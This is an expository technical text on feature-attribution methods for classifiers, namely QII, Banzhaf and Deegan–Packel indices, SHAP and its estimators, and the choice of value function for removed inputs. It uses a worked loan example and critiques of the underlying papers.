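Datta, Sen and Zick discuss one alternative to the Shapley value, among others, called the Banzhaf index, which weights all sets equally. With many inputs, most sets contain about half of them, so the index mainly reflects what happens when we replace many inputs at once. The Shapley value gives every set size the same total weight. They therefore prefer the Shapley value when small sets may matter and the Banzhaf index when large sets do.

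The Deegan–Packel index applies only when every set's influence is 0 or 1. It uses the minimal sets, whose influence is 1 but falls to 0 if any member is left out. In the loan example, these are the missed payment with short history and the missed payment with high debt. The index splits a credit of 1 equally among the members of each minimal set, then averages each input's credit over all the minimal sets.

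| Aggregate | Missed payment | Short history | High debt | Sum |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Shapley value | 2/3 | 1/6 | 1/6 | 1 |
| Banzhaf index | 3/4 | 1/4 | 1/4 | 5/4 |
| Deegan–Packel index | 1/2 | 1/4 | 1/4 | 1 |

If we merge two inputs into one, the merged input's Banzhaf index equals the sum of the original two indices, but its Shapley value may not equal the sum of the original Shapley values. Suppose the lender stores short history and high debt in a single field. The field's Banzhaf index is 1/2, the sum of the two earlier indices. Its Shapley value is also 1/2, but the separate inputs' Shapley values added up to only 1/3. A lender can therefore change the missed payment's Shapley value just by reorganizing its database.

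Datta, Sen and Zick connect the Deegan–Packel index to Chockler and Halpern's definition of responsibility. Under that definition, an input's responsibility is 1/(k + 1), where k is the smallest number of other inputs we must change before changing this one alters the outcome. For the loan applicant, k is 1 for every input, so the missed payment has the same responsibility as the other two inputs, 1/2.

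They also claim that the two measures agree for an election in which all 11 voters choose the same candidate. Each voter's responsibility is 1/6, because five others would have to switch first. But the Deegan–Packel indices must add up to 1, so each of the 11 identical voters should get 1/11. The paper's calculation gives 1/6 because it treats all 462 possible six-voter majorities as containing the voter in question, when only 252 do.

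None of these averages accounts for which changes are possible in practice. Datta, Sen and Zick suggest, for example, leaving larger sets out of the average if nobody can change more than a few inputs at once.

### The four choices

Datta, Sen and Zick generalize the method into a "transparency schema". Anyone who reports a QII value has made four choices, even if they don't state them.

| Choice | Usual version in the paper | An alternative |
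|---|---|---|
| Quantity of interest | One person's classification | The gap in approval rates between two groups |
| Intervention (how to replace an input) | Random draw from the data | A constant, such as another applicant's value |
| Difference measure | Subtraction | A distance between probability distributions |
| Aggregation | Shapley value | Banzhaf index |

Subtraction works when Q is a single number. If a classifier decides partly at random, the quantity of interest may be a distribution of outputs, and then we need a distance between two distributions, such as the Kullback–Leibler divergence. The loan example uses one applicant's refusal, a constant intervention, subtraction and the Shapley value.

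### What happens when the classifier can't see gender

Datta, Sen and Zick tested QII on classifiers they trained on two datasets. The classifiers trained on the Adult data, about 31,000 census records, predicted income. Those trained on the National Longitudinal Survey of Youth 1997, which followed Americans born from 1980 to 1984, used age, gender, race, region, smoking and drug history to predict whether a person had ever been arrested. None of these classifiers was in real use.

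They trained each type of classifier once with gender as an input and once without it. For each version, they measured gender's average QII and the association between gender and the predictions. One of the measures of association was mutual information, which is zero when two variables are independent.

| Classifier and data | Mutual information, with → without gender | Correlation, with → without gender | QII, with → without gender |
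|---|---|---|---|
| Logistic regression, income | 0.045 → 0.043 | 0.218 → 0.215 | 0.036 → 0 |
| Logistic regression, arrests | 0.049 → 0.050 | 0.265 → 0.253 | 0.135 → 0 |
| Kernel SVM, arrests | 0.047 → 0.053 | 0.247 → 0.260 | 0.149 → 0 |
| Decision forest, income | 0.044 → 0.043 | 0.218 → 0.215 | 0.012 → 0 |

The associations hardly change, and for the kernel SVM (a non-linear classifier) they even increase slightly. Someone who saw only the association couldn't tell whether the classifier used gender. QII drops to exactly zero, as it must, because replacing a value that the classifier never receives can't change its output. The experiment's main finding is that the other inputs carry enough information about gender to keep the association almost intact. An auditor who sees a zero for gender can therefore conclude that the classifier doesn't use that column, but not that men and women get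 similar results.

Datta, Sen and Zick also planted discrimination in the data. They assigned people random ZIP codes, chose some of the codes to be discriminatory, and gave everyone from the protected group in those areas a negative outcome. As the share of discriminatory codes grew, gender's influence on the income classifier rose almost linearly. Marital status, which had been the most influential input, became less influential. This is better evidence for QII than the zeros are, because the discrimination had a known size and the measure could have failed to track it.

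### Which inputs widen the gap between groups

When the quantity of interest is group disparity, QII can identify inputs that stand in for gender or race. The paper's charts and its definition use opposite signs. Under the definition, an input has positive influence if randomizing it reduces the gap. The charts show the change in the gap after randomizing, so they label such an input with a negative number. These are the charts' numbers for the inputs with the largest effects, along with race and sex in the arrests data.

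| Gap | Input | Change in the gap after randomizing |
|---|---|---|
| Income prediction, by sex | Marital status | −0.09 |
| | Sex | −0.07 |
| | Relationship | +0.09 |
| Arrest prediction, by race | Race | −0.01 |
| | Sex | −0.01 |
| | Smoking history | +0.05 |
| | Drug history | +0.08 |

The income classifier's use of marital status widens the gap between men and women more than its use of sex does. Drug history is correlated with race, but the arrest classifier's use of it narrows the gap between racial groups, which would be larger if the classifier received random drug histories. According to the paper's text, randomizing most of the arrest classifier's inputs increases the gap, but the chart shows an increase for only two of the six.

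Datta, Sen and Zick write that inputs with high QII for group disparity are proxies that cause the disparity, but this holds only for inputs that widen it. Drug history has the largest effect on the disparity in the arrests data, but it narrows the disparity. Whether a lender may lawfully use an input that widens the disparity is a separate question.

"Algorithmic Transparency via Quantitative Input Influence" says that a classifier would be fairer if it didn't use the inputs that widen the gap between groups, which goes further than the evidence. QII randomizes an input to a classifier that has already been trained. A lender that wanted to stop using the input would probably retrain the classifier without it, and the new version might rely more heavily on other proxies. For example, in the gender experiment on the income data, removing gender and retraining the decision forest reduced the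 correlation between gender and its predictions only from 0.218 to 0.215.

### Reports for individuals

Datta, Sen and Zick also propose giving people a personal report that shows the Shapley value of each input. Their example is a 23-year-old man from Vietnam who had never married, had left school after 11th grade, and worked in craft and repair. The classifier put him in the low-income group despite capital gains of $14,344, which was surprising because only 2.1% of people in the data with gains above $10,000 had low incomes. In his report, the inputs that counted most towards the low-income result were marital status, relationship and education, not ethnicity or country of origin, as he might have suspected.

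For another man, Mr Z, the report confirmed such a suspicion. The classifier predicted that he had been arrested, although he had no history of drug use or smoking. Race, birth year and gender contributed most to this prediction, which gave good reason to object to the classifier.

Mr X's report is harder to act on. It shows that the classifier relied on his marital status but not whether this was reasonable, and changing his marital status would not be a sensible way to improve a credit decision. His education also appears twice, as the label "11th" and as the code 7, so the report splits the influence of one fact between two inputs.

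### Sampling, speed and privacy

Calculating QII exactly for a group would mean combining every person in it with every possible replacement in the dataset. Datta, Sen and Zick use random samples instead. Hoeffding's inequality, a standard bound on how far a sample average can stray from the true average, shows that an error below ε has a probability of at least 1 − δ if the number of samples n satisfies

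n ≥ ln(2/δ) / (2ε²)

The required number of samples doesn't depend on the size of the dataset. For an error of 0.01 with 95% confidence, the formula gives about 18,400. Datta, Sen and Zick used 37,000, based on a looser version of the bound. The guarantee covers only the error from sampling the dataset. If the dataset doesn't represent the people the model will be used on, more samples won't correct that.

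Computing time depends mainly on how fast the model runs. With 37,000 samples on the Adult data, the Shapley values for one person took about 7 seconds for logistic regression and 9 seconds for a decision forest. The kernel SVM took 42 minutes. The Banzhaf index took about as long as the Shapley value in each case. Unary influences on group disparity took less than a second for every classifier except the SVM, which took nearly four minutes.

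Published influences could also reveal something about the people in the dataset. To prevent this, Datta, Sen and Zick use differential privacy, which adds enough random noise to hide any one person's effect on the result. Most QII measures need very little noise, because changing one record in a large dataset barely affects them. Group disparity needs more when one of the groups is small. Datta, Sen and Zick count a result as useless if the noise exceeds 0.005, and they report that this happens 8% of the time for a group of 311 people. However, with the noise level that their sensitivity bound requires, the standard formula gives about 46%, so private reports on small minorities are less reliable than the paper suggests.

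### Impossible people and rival axioms

The most common objection to QII is that replacing inputs independently can create a person who couldn't exist, such as someone whose education label is "Preschool" but whose education code is 7, the number for 11th grade. Zick, who co-wrote the QII paper, also co-wrote *Axiomatic Characterization of Data-Driven Influence Measures for Classification* (Sliwinski, Strobel and Zick, 2017), which gives the example of a classifier for medical records that has to classify pregnant men.

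*Problems with Shapley-value-based explanations as feature importance measures* (Kumar et al., 2020) explains that a model learns from realistic cases, so its outputs for impossible ones may be little more than guesses. QII averages these outputs into the explanation of a real person's result. Relationship's odd effect on the income gap may come partly from them, since replacing relationship without marital status produces many contradictory records.

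The problem is less serious for an auditor who only wants to know whether a model responds to gender at all, because a response to an unrealistic record still shows that it does. It is more serious if Mr X wants to know how much his marital status contributed, because that number now depends partly on how the model treats unrealistic records.

Critics have also questioned the axioms. Kumar and colleagues share Datta, Sen and Zick's doubt about additivity, but their main example applies to the Shapley value whichever axioms we derive it from. The example is a model that multiplies its inputs, which are independent and each average zero. Every input then gets an equal share of the output, even if one has an extreme value and the others are close to typical. In one sense this is correct, since randomizing any one input brings the expected output to zero, but the equal shares don't show which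 value was unusual.

Sliwinski and colleagues criticize QII for its computing cost and for needing the model's outputs on cases outside the dataset. They propose a measure that uses only existing cases and their classifications. Two of its six axioms do most to set it apart. Monotonicity, which here differs from Young's condition, requires that if old age supposedly explains a refusal, finding an older person who was also refused must not weaken the explanation, and finding an older person who was accepted must not strengthen it. The non-bias axiom requires every influence to average zero if the other cases' classifications are random. Together with four more technical axioms, these lead to the formula

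φ(x) = Σ over the other cases y of (y − x) × α(distance between x and y) × s(x, y)

where s is 1 if x and y have the same classification and −1 if they don't, and α is any non-negative weighting of distance.

One of the axioms requires the influences to rotate along with the data. This makes sense for points in space, but rotating loan data would mix age with income. The formula also handles the loan refusal badly. Suppose the dataset contains each of the eight possible applicants once, and we weight cases by one over the squared distance, as Sliwinski and colleagues do in their experiments. The missed payment then gets an influence of 1/3, while short history and high debt get −2/3 each. Read literally, this means a short history made the refusal less likely, which is never true of this model. The influence is negative because the most similar applicant without a short history was also refused,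 which lowers the value the formula gives to short history.

A measure that never queries the model also can't distinguish the inputs the model uses from those that are only correlated with them. Sliwinski and colleagues applied their formula to 398,684 records from a Chicago police list that scored people's risk of being involved in a shooting. The scoring algorithm didn't use race, yet in one of their two worked examples the formula gave race more influence than the person's narcotics arrest, which the algorithm did use. They acknowledge that only black-box access could establish that race wasn't an input. With that access, QII would have given race an influence of exactly zero.

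## Dividing a prediction among its inputs with SHAP

Like QII, SHAP can use the Shapley value to divide a single prediction among its inputs. *A Unified Approach to Interpreting Model Predictions* (Lundberg and Lee, 2017) added a theorem meant to show that LIME and similar methods should return Shapley values too. It also introduced KernelSHAP, which estimates those values with a weighted regression like LIME's.

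### Additive explanations and the uniqueness theorem

Lundberg and Lee treat an explanation as a small model in its own right. Each of the n inputs is either on (1) or off (0), and the explanation has the form

g(z′) = φ₀ + φ₁z′₁ + … + φₙz′ₙ

where φ₀ is the output with every input off and φᵢ is the attribution of input i. They call every method that produces such a formula an additive feature attribution method. They count six existing ones, including LIME, QII and DeepLIFT, which passes credit backwards through a neural network.

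"Additive" describes the explanation, which can be additive even when the model isn't. In the loan example, the explanation built from the Shapley values matches the model's output of 1 for the refused applicant and 0 for the reference applicant. For someone whose only problem is a missed payment, the explanation outputs 2/3, although the model outputs 1, a refusal.

Lundberg and Lee want three properties from an additive explanation.

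- **Local accuracy:** the explanation's output equals the model's output for the explained case. If φ₀ is the reference output, this is the efficiency property.
- **Missingness:** an input that is already off in the explained case gets zero. For a text classifier, this could be a word that doesn't occur in the document.
- **Consistency:** if the model changes so that an input adds at least as much to every coalition as before, its attribution doesn't fall. This is Young's strong monotonicity, applied to models.

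Lundberg and Lee's theorem states that only Shapley values satisfy local accuracy, missingness and consistency. If so, any of the six additive methods that returns other values must violate local accuracy or consistency, because all six satisfy missingness. Lundberg and Lee apply this argument to LIME, whose kernel and penalty they describe as heuristic choices.

In the loan example, LIME breaks local accuracy because its coefficients needn't add up to the right total. It doesn't break consistency there, because each coefficient is a weighted average, with no negative weights, of what the input adds to coalitions of the other two. Consistency can fail when LIME limits the number of inputs. Suppose we ask for one input, and income adds 1 to every coalition while age adds 0.5. LIME picks income. If the model changes so that age adds 2, LIME picks age and income's coefficient drops to zero,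 although income still adds 1.

The theorem is false as stated, because Lundberg and Lee left out symmetry, which they thought consistency made redundant. An online comment, *The uniqueness of SHAP depends on how you handle external information*, points out that we can weight the possible orders of adding inputs however we like and still satisfy the theorem's conditions. For example, if we use only the order history, debt, payment, high debt gets 1 for the refusal and short history gets 0, although the model treats them identically. These attributions still add up to 1 and satisfy consistency.

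*Mathematically rigorous proofs for Shapley explanations*, a bachelor's thesis by van Batenburg (2025), gives a similar counterexample and proves a corrected theorem that includes symmetry. It also corrects the weights in the formula printed with the original theorem. For the loan, the printed formula would require the factorial of −1.

It is sometimes reasonable to weight the orders unequally. The online comment describes a doctor who examines an injured arm before ordering an X-ray. The examination can change the estimated probability of a fracture a lot, but it would change little if the X-ray came first. Giving the two orders equal weight therefore understates what the examination contributes in practice. A lender that always checks payment records first could similarly argue for attributing the whole refusal to the missed payment. Equal weights seem a sensible default for a model that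 receives all its inputs at once, but they don't follow from Lundberg and Lee's three properties and have to be assumed separately.

### The KernelSHAP regression

Lundberg and Lee also worked out which kernel makes LIME's regression return Shapley values. There is no penalty, the loss is still a weighted squared error, and a coalition of s inputs gets the weight

π(s) = (n − 1) / [ C(n, s) × s × (n − s) ]

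where C(n, s) is the number of coalitions of that size. For the empty and full coalitions, the formula divides by zero, which makes their weights infinite. In practice, this means that the regression must match the model exactly at those two points. Here are the weights for the three loan inputs, next to LIME's at a kernel width of 0.95.

| Inputs kept at the applicant's values | KernelSHAP weight | LIME weight |
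|---|---|---|
| 0 (the reference applicant) | Infinite | 1/27 |
| 1 | 1/3 | 1/9 |
| 2 | 1/3 | 1/3 |
| 3 (the refused applicant) | Infinite | 1 |

The two infinite weights fix φ₀ at 0 and the sum of the attributions at 1. Short history and high debt are interchangeable in the model, so they get the same attribution, h, which leaves 1 − 2h for the missed payment. The other six coalitions all have equal weight, so we can add up their squared errors without weighting them.

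| Coalition | Model | Explanation | Squared error |
|---|---|---|---|
| Missed payment | 1 | 1 − 2h | 4h² |
| Short history | 0 | h | h² |
| High debt | 0 | h | h² |
| Missed payment, short history | 1 | 1 − h | h² |
| Missed payment, high debt | 1 | 1 − h | h² |
| Short history, high debt | 1 | 2h | (1 − 2h)² |

The total is 8h² + (1 − 2h)², which is smallest when h = 1/6. The attributions are therefore 2/3, 1/6 and 1/6, the same values we got by averaging over the six orders.

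At unlimited width, LIME also gives these six coalitions equal weight. With three inputs, it then differs from SHAP only in that its surrogate doesn't have to match the model's outputs for the refused applicant and the reference applicant. LIME therefore returns 3/4, 1/4 and 1/4. Requiring the surrogate to match both outputs lowers each coefficient by 1/12.

With more inputs, KernelSHAP's weights are no longer equal. With ten, a coalition of one or nine inputs gets a weight of 0.1, and a coalition of five gets about 0.0014. The weights are still symmetric, so a coalition close to the reference counts as much as one equally close to the applicant. LIME's weights are not symmetric at any finite kernel width, because they fall with distance from the applicant.

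The symmetry comes from averaging over orders. Every order has a reverse, so an input joins early, when most inputs still have the reference's values, as often as it joins late, when most have the applicant's. This suits SHAP, which divides the whole difference between the applicant's output and the reference's among the inputs. LIME describes how the model behaves near the applicant, and the reference applicant's output has little bearing on that.

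### Why SHAP and QII can give the same numbers

For the loan, replacing the applicant's values, as QII does, gave the same attributions as adding them to the reference, as SHAP does. We can now prove that this holds for any model.

Let N be the set of all inputs. Let v(T) be the expected output when the inputs in T keep the applicant's values and random draws replace the rest. If the quantity of interest is the applicant's own output f(x), QII's influence of a set S is

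ι(S) = f(x) − v(N∖S)

because replacing S leaves only the other inputs, N∖S, at their actual values. In game theory, ι is the dual of v. Sliwinski and colleagues describe QII as the Shapley value of this game.

Now take an input i outside S, and let T be all the inputs except i and those in S. Then

ι(S ∪ {i}) − ι(S) = v(N∖S) − v(N∖(S ∪ {i})) = v(T ∪ {i}) − v(T)

So adding i to S in QII produces the same change as adding i to T in SHAP. For example, the change is 1 both when QII adds high debt to a replaced set that contains the missed payment and when SHAP adds high debt to a coalition that contains short history.

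The two contributions also have the same weight. The Shapley formula multiplies the first by |S|! (n − |S| − 1)! / n!. T has n − |S| − 1 members, so the formula multiplies the second by (n − |S| − 1)! |S|! / n!, which is equal. As S runs through every set without i, so does T, and the two Shapley values are therefore sums of the same terms.

The proof assumes that both methods explain the same output and draw replacements in the same way. Datta and colleagues use marginal removal. Lundberg and Lee define SHAP with conditional removal, then simplify the calculation by assuming that the inputs are independent, which reduces conditional removal to marginal removal. They describe QII as equivalent to SHAP in that case. Sarpong and Commey note that the two kinds of removal agree only when the inputs are independent. For correlated inputs, QII therefore matches SHAP with marginal removal, but generally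 not SHAP as Lundberg and Lee first defined it.

### When the output is a decision, a score or a group's approval rate

QII's examples mostly concern decisions, while SHAP users often explain a score, a probability or log odds. The choice of output can change the attributions a lot. Suppose the loan model calculates an applicant's log odds of default as −2, plus 2 for a missed payment, 1 for a short history and 1 for high debt, and refuses anyone whose probability of default is at least 50%. Its decisions are exactly those of the running example, but the Shapley values depend on whether we explain the decision, the probability or the log odds.

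| Output | Missed payment | Short history | High debt | Missed payment's share |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Log odds of default | 2 | 1 | 1 | 50% |
| Probability of default | 0.41 | 0.18 | 0.18 | 54% |
| Refusal (1 or 0) | 0.67 | 0.17 | 0.17 | 67% |

The threshold causes most of the difference. A missed payment is enough for a refusal by itself, and the decision does not depend on how far the applicant is beyond the threshold. A person who wants to know why the bank refused her should get the bottom row, while the top row suits someone checking how the model scores risk.

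QII also measures an input's influence on group outcomes, and we can calculate some of these influences from individual SHAP values. If the model's output is approval, an input's Shapley influence on women's approval rate is the average of that input's SHAP values over the women, because Shapley values are additive. For the gap between women's and men's approval rates, we can subtract the men's average from the women's. But Datta and colleagues use the gap's absolute value, so this works only if the same group stays ahead whichever inputs we randomize. Otherwise, we have to calculate the group influence directly.

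SHAP always uses the Shapley value, whereas someone using QII can also combine marginal influences in another way, such as with the Banzhaf index, or report unary influence.

### How people divide credit

Lundberg and Lee tested whether people divide credit the way SHAP does. They assumed that a good explanation of a model should agree with explanations from people who understand the model. Workers on Amazon Mechanical Turk read about one of two simple models and assigned credit for the model's output to its inputs.

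The first model gave a patient a sickness score of 5 for either fever or cough alone, 2 for both together, and 0 for neither. Thirty people divided the score of a patient with both symptoms between the two symptoms. The second model was presented as a story about three men who together earned a profit based on the most questions any one of them got right. They got 5, 4 and 0 right, so the profit was $5, and 52 people divided it among the men.

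Lundberg and Lee took the most common answer in each group and found that it agreed much more strongly with SHAP than with LIME or DeepLIFT. SHAP gives each symptom 1. It gives the three men $3, $2 and $0. The first two split the first $4 equally because either could have earned it, and the first man also gets the last dollar, which only he could have earned.

The sickness example is weak evidence for Shapley values in particular. The symptoms are interchangeable, so any symmetric method whose values add up to 2 must give each symptom 1. An unpenalized LIME fit over all four combinations also gives each symptom 1 when the kernel width is unlimited. As the kernel narrows, both values move towards −3. That correctly describes the effect of losing one symptom, which raises the score from 2 to 5, though it looks strange as a division of credit.

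The story about the three men is a better test, because an equal split or giving everything to the winner would also have added up to $5. But it is only one story, and the most common answer doesn't show how many people answered differently. Both tasks also asked people to divide an amount, which favours a method whose numbers add up to that amount.

A NIPS reviewer of *A Unified Approach to Interpreting Model Predictions* (2017) said the cases had been "chosen to favor SHAP". The reviewer suggested a counterexample, an image filter that outputs zero unless it finds a good enough match to a pattern. If it finds no match, a person might give every pixel zero importance, while SHAP may give positive credit to pixels that resemble the pattern and negative credit to the rest. The reviewer later wrote that Lundberg and Lee had addressed the concerns, but the published study still has only two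 settings. It shows that SHAP can agree with people's intuitions about sharing credit, but doesn't test whether SHAP helps anyone understand or use a model.

### Sampling error

An exact calculation for an arbitrary model requires the values of all 2ⁿ coalitions. If the reference is a set of cases, each value is an average over that set. With 100 reference cases, evaluating 2,000 coalitions takes 200,000 model runs.

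KernelSHAP avoids the full calculation by sampling coalitions and fitting the regression to those. Each run of the model helps to estimate every attribution, whereas Štrumbelj and Kononenko's sampling method estimates each one separately. Lundberg and Lee compared the two methods on two decision trees, one that used all 10 of its inputs and one that used 3 of its 100, repeating each estimate 200 times. KernelSHAP was more accurate for the same number of model runs.

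KernelSHAP's attributions always add up to the right total because the regression forces them to, even when they are inaccurate. Suppose it explained the loan refusal from just two coalitions besides the fixed ones: the missed payment alone, and the other two inputs together. The best fit would give the missed payment 1/2 and the other two inputs 1/2 between them. These add up to exactly 1, but the correct division is 2/3 and 1/3.

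The SHAP software library, which Lundberg and Lee released with the paper, reduces the error in two ways. Whenever it draws a coalition, it also draws the complement, so every input is on in exactly half of the sample. If the limit on model runs allows it to run every coalition of a certain size, it does so instead of sampling them. For the three loan inputs, it runs all eight coalitions, so there is no sampling error.

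### Exact values for trees

TreeSHAP, introduced in *Consistent Individualized Feature Attribution for Tree Ensembles* (2018), computes exact Shapley values for decision trees without going through the coalitions one by one. It uses the tree's structure, so unlike KernelSHAP it works only on tree-based models.

The main idea is to track which coalitions reach each leaf. Suppose the loan model is a tree that first checks for a missed payment, then for a short history and then for high debt. Two of its leaves are refusals. With the single accepted applicant as the reference, every coalition that includes the missed payment reaches the first of these leaves. Only the coalition of short history and high debt reaches the second. We can find each input's Shapley value for each leaf and add these values across the leaves.

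| Leaf | Missed payment | Short history | High debt |
|---|---|---|---|
| Refusal for a missed payment | 1 | 0 | 0 |
| Refusal for short history and high debt | −1/3 | 1/6 | 1/6 |
| Total | 2/3 | 1/6 | 1/6 |

The missed payment gets −1/3 at the second leaf because adding it to short history and high debt sends the case to the first leaf instead.

TreeSHAP tracks all coalitions together as it moves down the tree. Because the Shapley weights depend on coalition size, it records the proportion of coalitions of each size that go down each branch. When a tree splits on an input outside the coalition, the original version sends the coalition down both branches, in proportion to the training cases that went each way. This is one choice of what stands in for a removed input, and TreeSHAP's values are exact only for that choice.

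Additivity lets the algorithm handle an ensemble by adding the results for each tree. Its running time is proportional to TLD², where T is the number of trees, L the largest number of leaves in a tree and D the maximum depth. For 100 trees of depth 4 with 16 leaves each, TLD² is 25,600, however many inputs the model has.

### Newer estimators

Users of neural networks and other models still have to sample. KernelSHAP's usual sampling favours very small and very large coalitions. With ten inputs, about 39% of draws have one or nine inputs on. In *Provably Accurate Shapley Value Estimation via Leverage Score Sampling*, Musco and Witter (2024) instead draw coalitions according to their leverage scores, which measure how much each coalition can affect a regression.

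Calculating leverage scores for every coalition would normally take as much computation as the original problem. Musco and Witter proved that here the score is 1/C(n, s), one divided by the number of coalitions of the same size. To sample by leverage score, we pick a size from 1 to n − 1 uniformly at random, then a random coalition of that size. With ten inputs, the share of draws with one or nine inputs on falls to 22%. Their method, Leverage SHAP, also draws complements and avoids repeats, as the SHAP library does.

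They tested it on eight datasets, using tree models so that TreeSHAP could supply the correct values. They measured the squared error of the attributions, divided by the sum of the squares of the correct ones. These are the average errors on four of the datasets when each method evaluated ten coalitions per input.

| Dataset | Basic KernelSHAP | KernelSHAP in the SHAP library | Leverage SHAP |
|---|---|---|---|
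| California | 0.030 | 0.0030 | 0.0002 |
| Adult | 0.060 | 0.010 | 0.004 |
| NHANES | 0.054 | 0.007 | 0.005 |
| Communities | 0.118 | 0.023 | 0.014 |

Musco and Witter report that their method has about half the error of the library's version of KernelSHAP on average, with reductions ranging from about 30% on the NHANES dataset to more than 90% on California. On most of these datasets, the library's version improves on basic KernelSHAP by more than their method improves on the library's version. They found that drawing each subset of inputs along with its complement by itself cut the error by a factor of about four or more.

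They also proved that Leverage SHAP needs roughly n log n coalitions, up to a constant factor, to reach a given accuracy. KernelSHAP had no comparable guarantee when they first submitted the paper, though they note that later work has supplied one. The bound on the attributions' error depends on how well an additive explanation can fit the value function, so a model with strong interactions between inputs needs more samples. In their experiments, the error grew as this fit got worse.

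Interactions matter less if we fit something more flexible than an additive formula. Witter, Liu and Musco (2025), in *Regression-adjusted Monte Carlo Estimators for Shapley Values and Probabilistic Values*, do this in four steps.

1. Draw a sample of coalitions and find their values.
2. Fit boosted trees that predict a coalition's value from the inputs it contains.
3. Calculate the Shapley values of the fitted trees exactly.
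4. Use sampled coalitions to estimate the Shapley values of what the trees got wrong, and add these to the first set.

Additivity makes the last step valid, because the value function is the sum of the trees' predictions and their errors. Using the same coalitions for fitting and correction is risky, because the trees' errors are too small on the coalitions they were fitted to. Witter and colleagues therefore split the sample into ten parts and, for each part, fit the trees on the other nine and correct them on that one. The resulting estimate is unbiased, meaning that its errors average to zero over repeated samples, but it takes 2.6 to 9.9 times as long to compute as the version without splitting.

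With 40 coalitions per input, its average error over eight datasets was 3.4 times lower than Leverage SHAP's, 6.5 times lower than KernelSHAP's and 11 times lower than that of Permutation SHAP, which samples orders of adding inputs. Some of this advantage may come from the test, because the models for datasets with 30 or more inputs were random forests, which boosted trees should approximate easily. But that can't explain all of it, because the error was about 31 times lower than Leverage SHAP's on the Adult data, where the model was a neural network.

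The method does worse than KernelSHAP when there are too few coalitions to fit the trees well. Witter and colleagues note that Proxy SPEX, a related method from the same period, beats KernelSHAP with up to about five coalitions per input, so it may be the better choice when each model run takes a lot of computation.

With 40 coalitions per input, even KernelSHAP's average error corresponds to about 3% of the attributions' overall size, and the tree-based method reduces it to about 1%. In the loan example, changing the reference moved the missed payment's share by 11 percentage points. With that many coalitions, the choice of reference can easily matter more than the choice of estimator.

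## Deciding what stands in for a removed input

A model can't run with an input missing, so every method that removes inputs must replace them with something. The choice of replacement determines the value function v, which the Shapley formula then divides among the inputs.

### Three value functions

Let f be the model, x the case being explained and S the coalition of inputs that keep their actual values. The subscript −S marks the remaining inputs. Sarpong and Commey list three common value functions.

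- **Single reference:** v(S) = f(xₛ, r₋ₛ). The remaining inputs take their values from one reference case, r.
- **Marginal removal:** v(S) = E[f(xₛ, X₋ₛ)]. The remaining inputs take their values from randomly chosen cases, whatever the values in S are, and v is the average output.
- **Conditional removal:** v(S) = E[f(X) | Xₛ = xₛ]. Here v is the average output over cases that share the explained case's values in S.

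Marginal removal averages the model's output over many reference cases. Because Shapley values are additive, the resulting values are the averages of those we would get by using each reference case alone.

The methods' definitions don't always match what their software computes. For QII and SHAP, this table follows a comparison by Kumar and colleagues.

| Method | What stands in for a removed input |
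|---|---|
| LIME, text and images | A single reference: a deleted word or a grey patch |
| LIME, tables | Marginal draws, separately for each column |
| QII | Marginal draws, separately for each replaced input |
| KernelSHAP | Conditional by definition, marginal in practice |
| TreeSHAP, original version | Conditional by definition, estimated from the training cases in each branch |
| TreeSHAP, interventional version | Marginal draws from a reference set |

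LIME doesn't calculate Shapley values, but its altered cases still depend on this choice. It also matters whether we draw the inputs separately or together. In *The Many Shapley Values for Model Explanation*, Sundararajan and Najmi (2019) consider a model that multiplies two yes-or-no inputs. In the data, both inputs are 1 in half the cases and 0 in the other half. The average output is 1/2 if we draw the inputs together and 1/4 if we draw them separately. Like Kumar and colleagues, Sundararajan and Najmi describe QII's draws as separate, although Datta and colleagues define QII with the replaced inputs drawn together.

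The original TreeSHAP is only loosely conditional. Sundararajan and Najmi report that Lundberg told them it assumes the inputs follow "the distribution generated by the tree". A tree holds no information about a column it never splits on, so that column gets zero attribution, however strongly it is correlated with the others.

### An input that the model doesn't read

Suppose a lender's model refuses everyone who has missed a payment and uses no other input. The lender's data also includes postcodes. Half the population lives in area A, where everyone has missed a payment, and half in area B, where nobody has, so postcode perfectly predicts missed payments. One applicant lives in area A, has missed a payment and is refused.

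| Inputs kept at the applicant's values | v, marginal removal | v, conditional removal |
|---|---|---|
| None | 1/2 | 1/2 |
| Missed payment | 1 | 1 |
| Postcode | 1/2 | 1 |
| Both | 1 | 1 |

The only difference is in the third row. Keeping the postcode and drawing the payment record at random leads to a refusal in half the draws, whereas all the real people in area A are refused.

With marginal removal, the missed payment adds 1/2 whether it comes first or second, and the postcode adds nothing, so their Shapley values are 1/2 and 0. With conditional removal, whichever input comes first adds 1/2 and the other adds nothing, so each gets 1/4. *Feature relevance quantification in explainable AI* (Janzing, Minorics and Blöbaum, 2019) gives the same calculation for two abstract inputs.

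The same effect occurs with real data. Sundararajan and Najmi trained a linear model on the records of 442 diabetes patients that used only three of the ten inputs. Conditional removal gave non-zero attributions to the other seven. Chen and colleagues predicted five-year mortality from four inputs in a US health survey of 25,535 people. When they added body mass index to the explanation but not to the model, body mass index received credit and the other inputs' shares of the credit shrank.

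Shapley's theorem doesn't determine which value function to use. Sundararajan and Najmi conclude that, until we choose that function, the uniqueness result is meaningless as a defence of any one attribution method. Van Batenburg accordingly fixes the removal rule before stating the corrected theorem. Sundararajan and Najmi also prove a uniqueness result for attributions that use a single reference case, with axioms that apply to the model instead of v. One axiom requires, for example, that the attributions stay the same when we measure temperature in Fahrenheit instead of Celsius. But the result assumes that we already have a reference case, so we can't use it to choose one.

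### The argument for marginal removal

Janzing and colleagues argue that an attribution should measure the effect of intervening on the model's inputs. They separate the applicant's real circumstances from the values that someone enters into the model. If we overwrite the postcode field with "A", the payment field keeps whatever value it had. In the notation of the computer scientist Judea Pearl, where do(…) means setting a variable by intervention,

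E[f(X) | do(Xₛ = xₛ)] = E[f(xₛ, X₋ₛ)]

which is marginal removal. The only causal knowledge this requires is that the inputs cause the output. Conditioning on area A instead changes what we expect the payment field to contain, so the postcode gets credit for the payment's effect. On this view, KernelSHAP's shortcut of treating the inputs as independent was the right calculation all along.

Their experiments add little to the argument. They used linear models and treated an input's coefficient times its distance from the average as the correct attribution. Marginal removal came closer to this value than conditional removal did, both on simulated data and on measurements from smartphones. But for a linear model, the exact Shapley values under marginal removal equal this value by definition. The experiments therefore show that conditional removal measures something different, which its defenders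 would accept.

Rozenfeld (2024), in *Causal Analysis of Shapley Values*, gives a formula for how much credit an unread input receives. Suppose a linear model has two inputs with mean 0, variance 1 and correlation ρ, and its coefficients are β₁ and β₂. Conditional removal gives the first input

φ₁ = β₁x₁ + (ρ/2)(β₂x₁ − β₁x₂)

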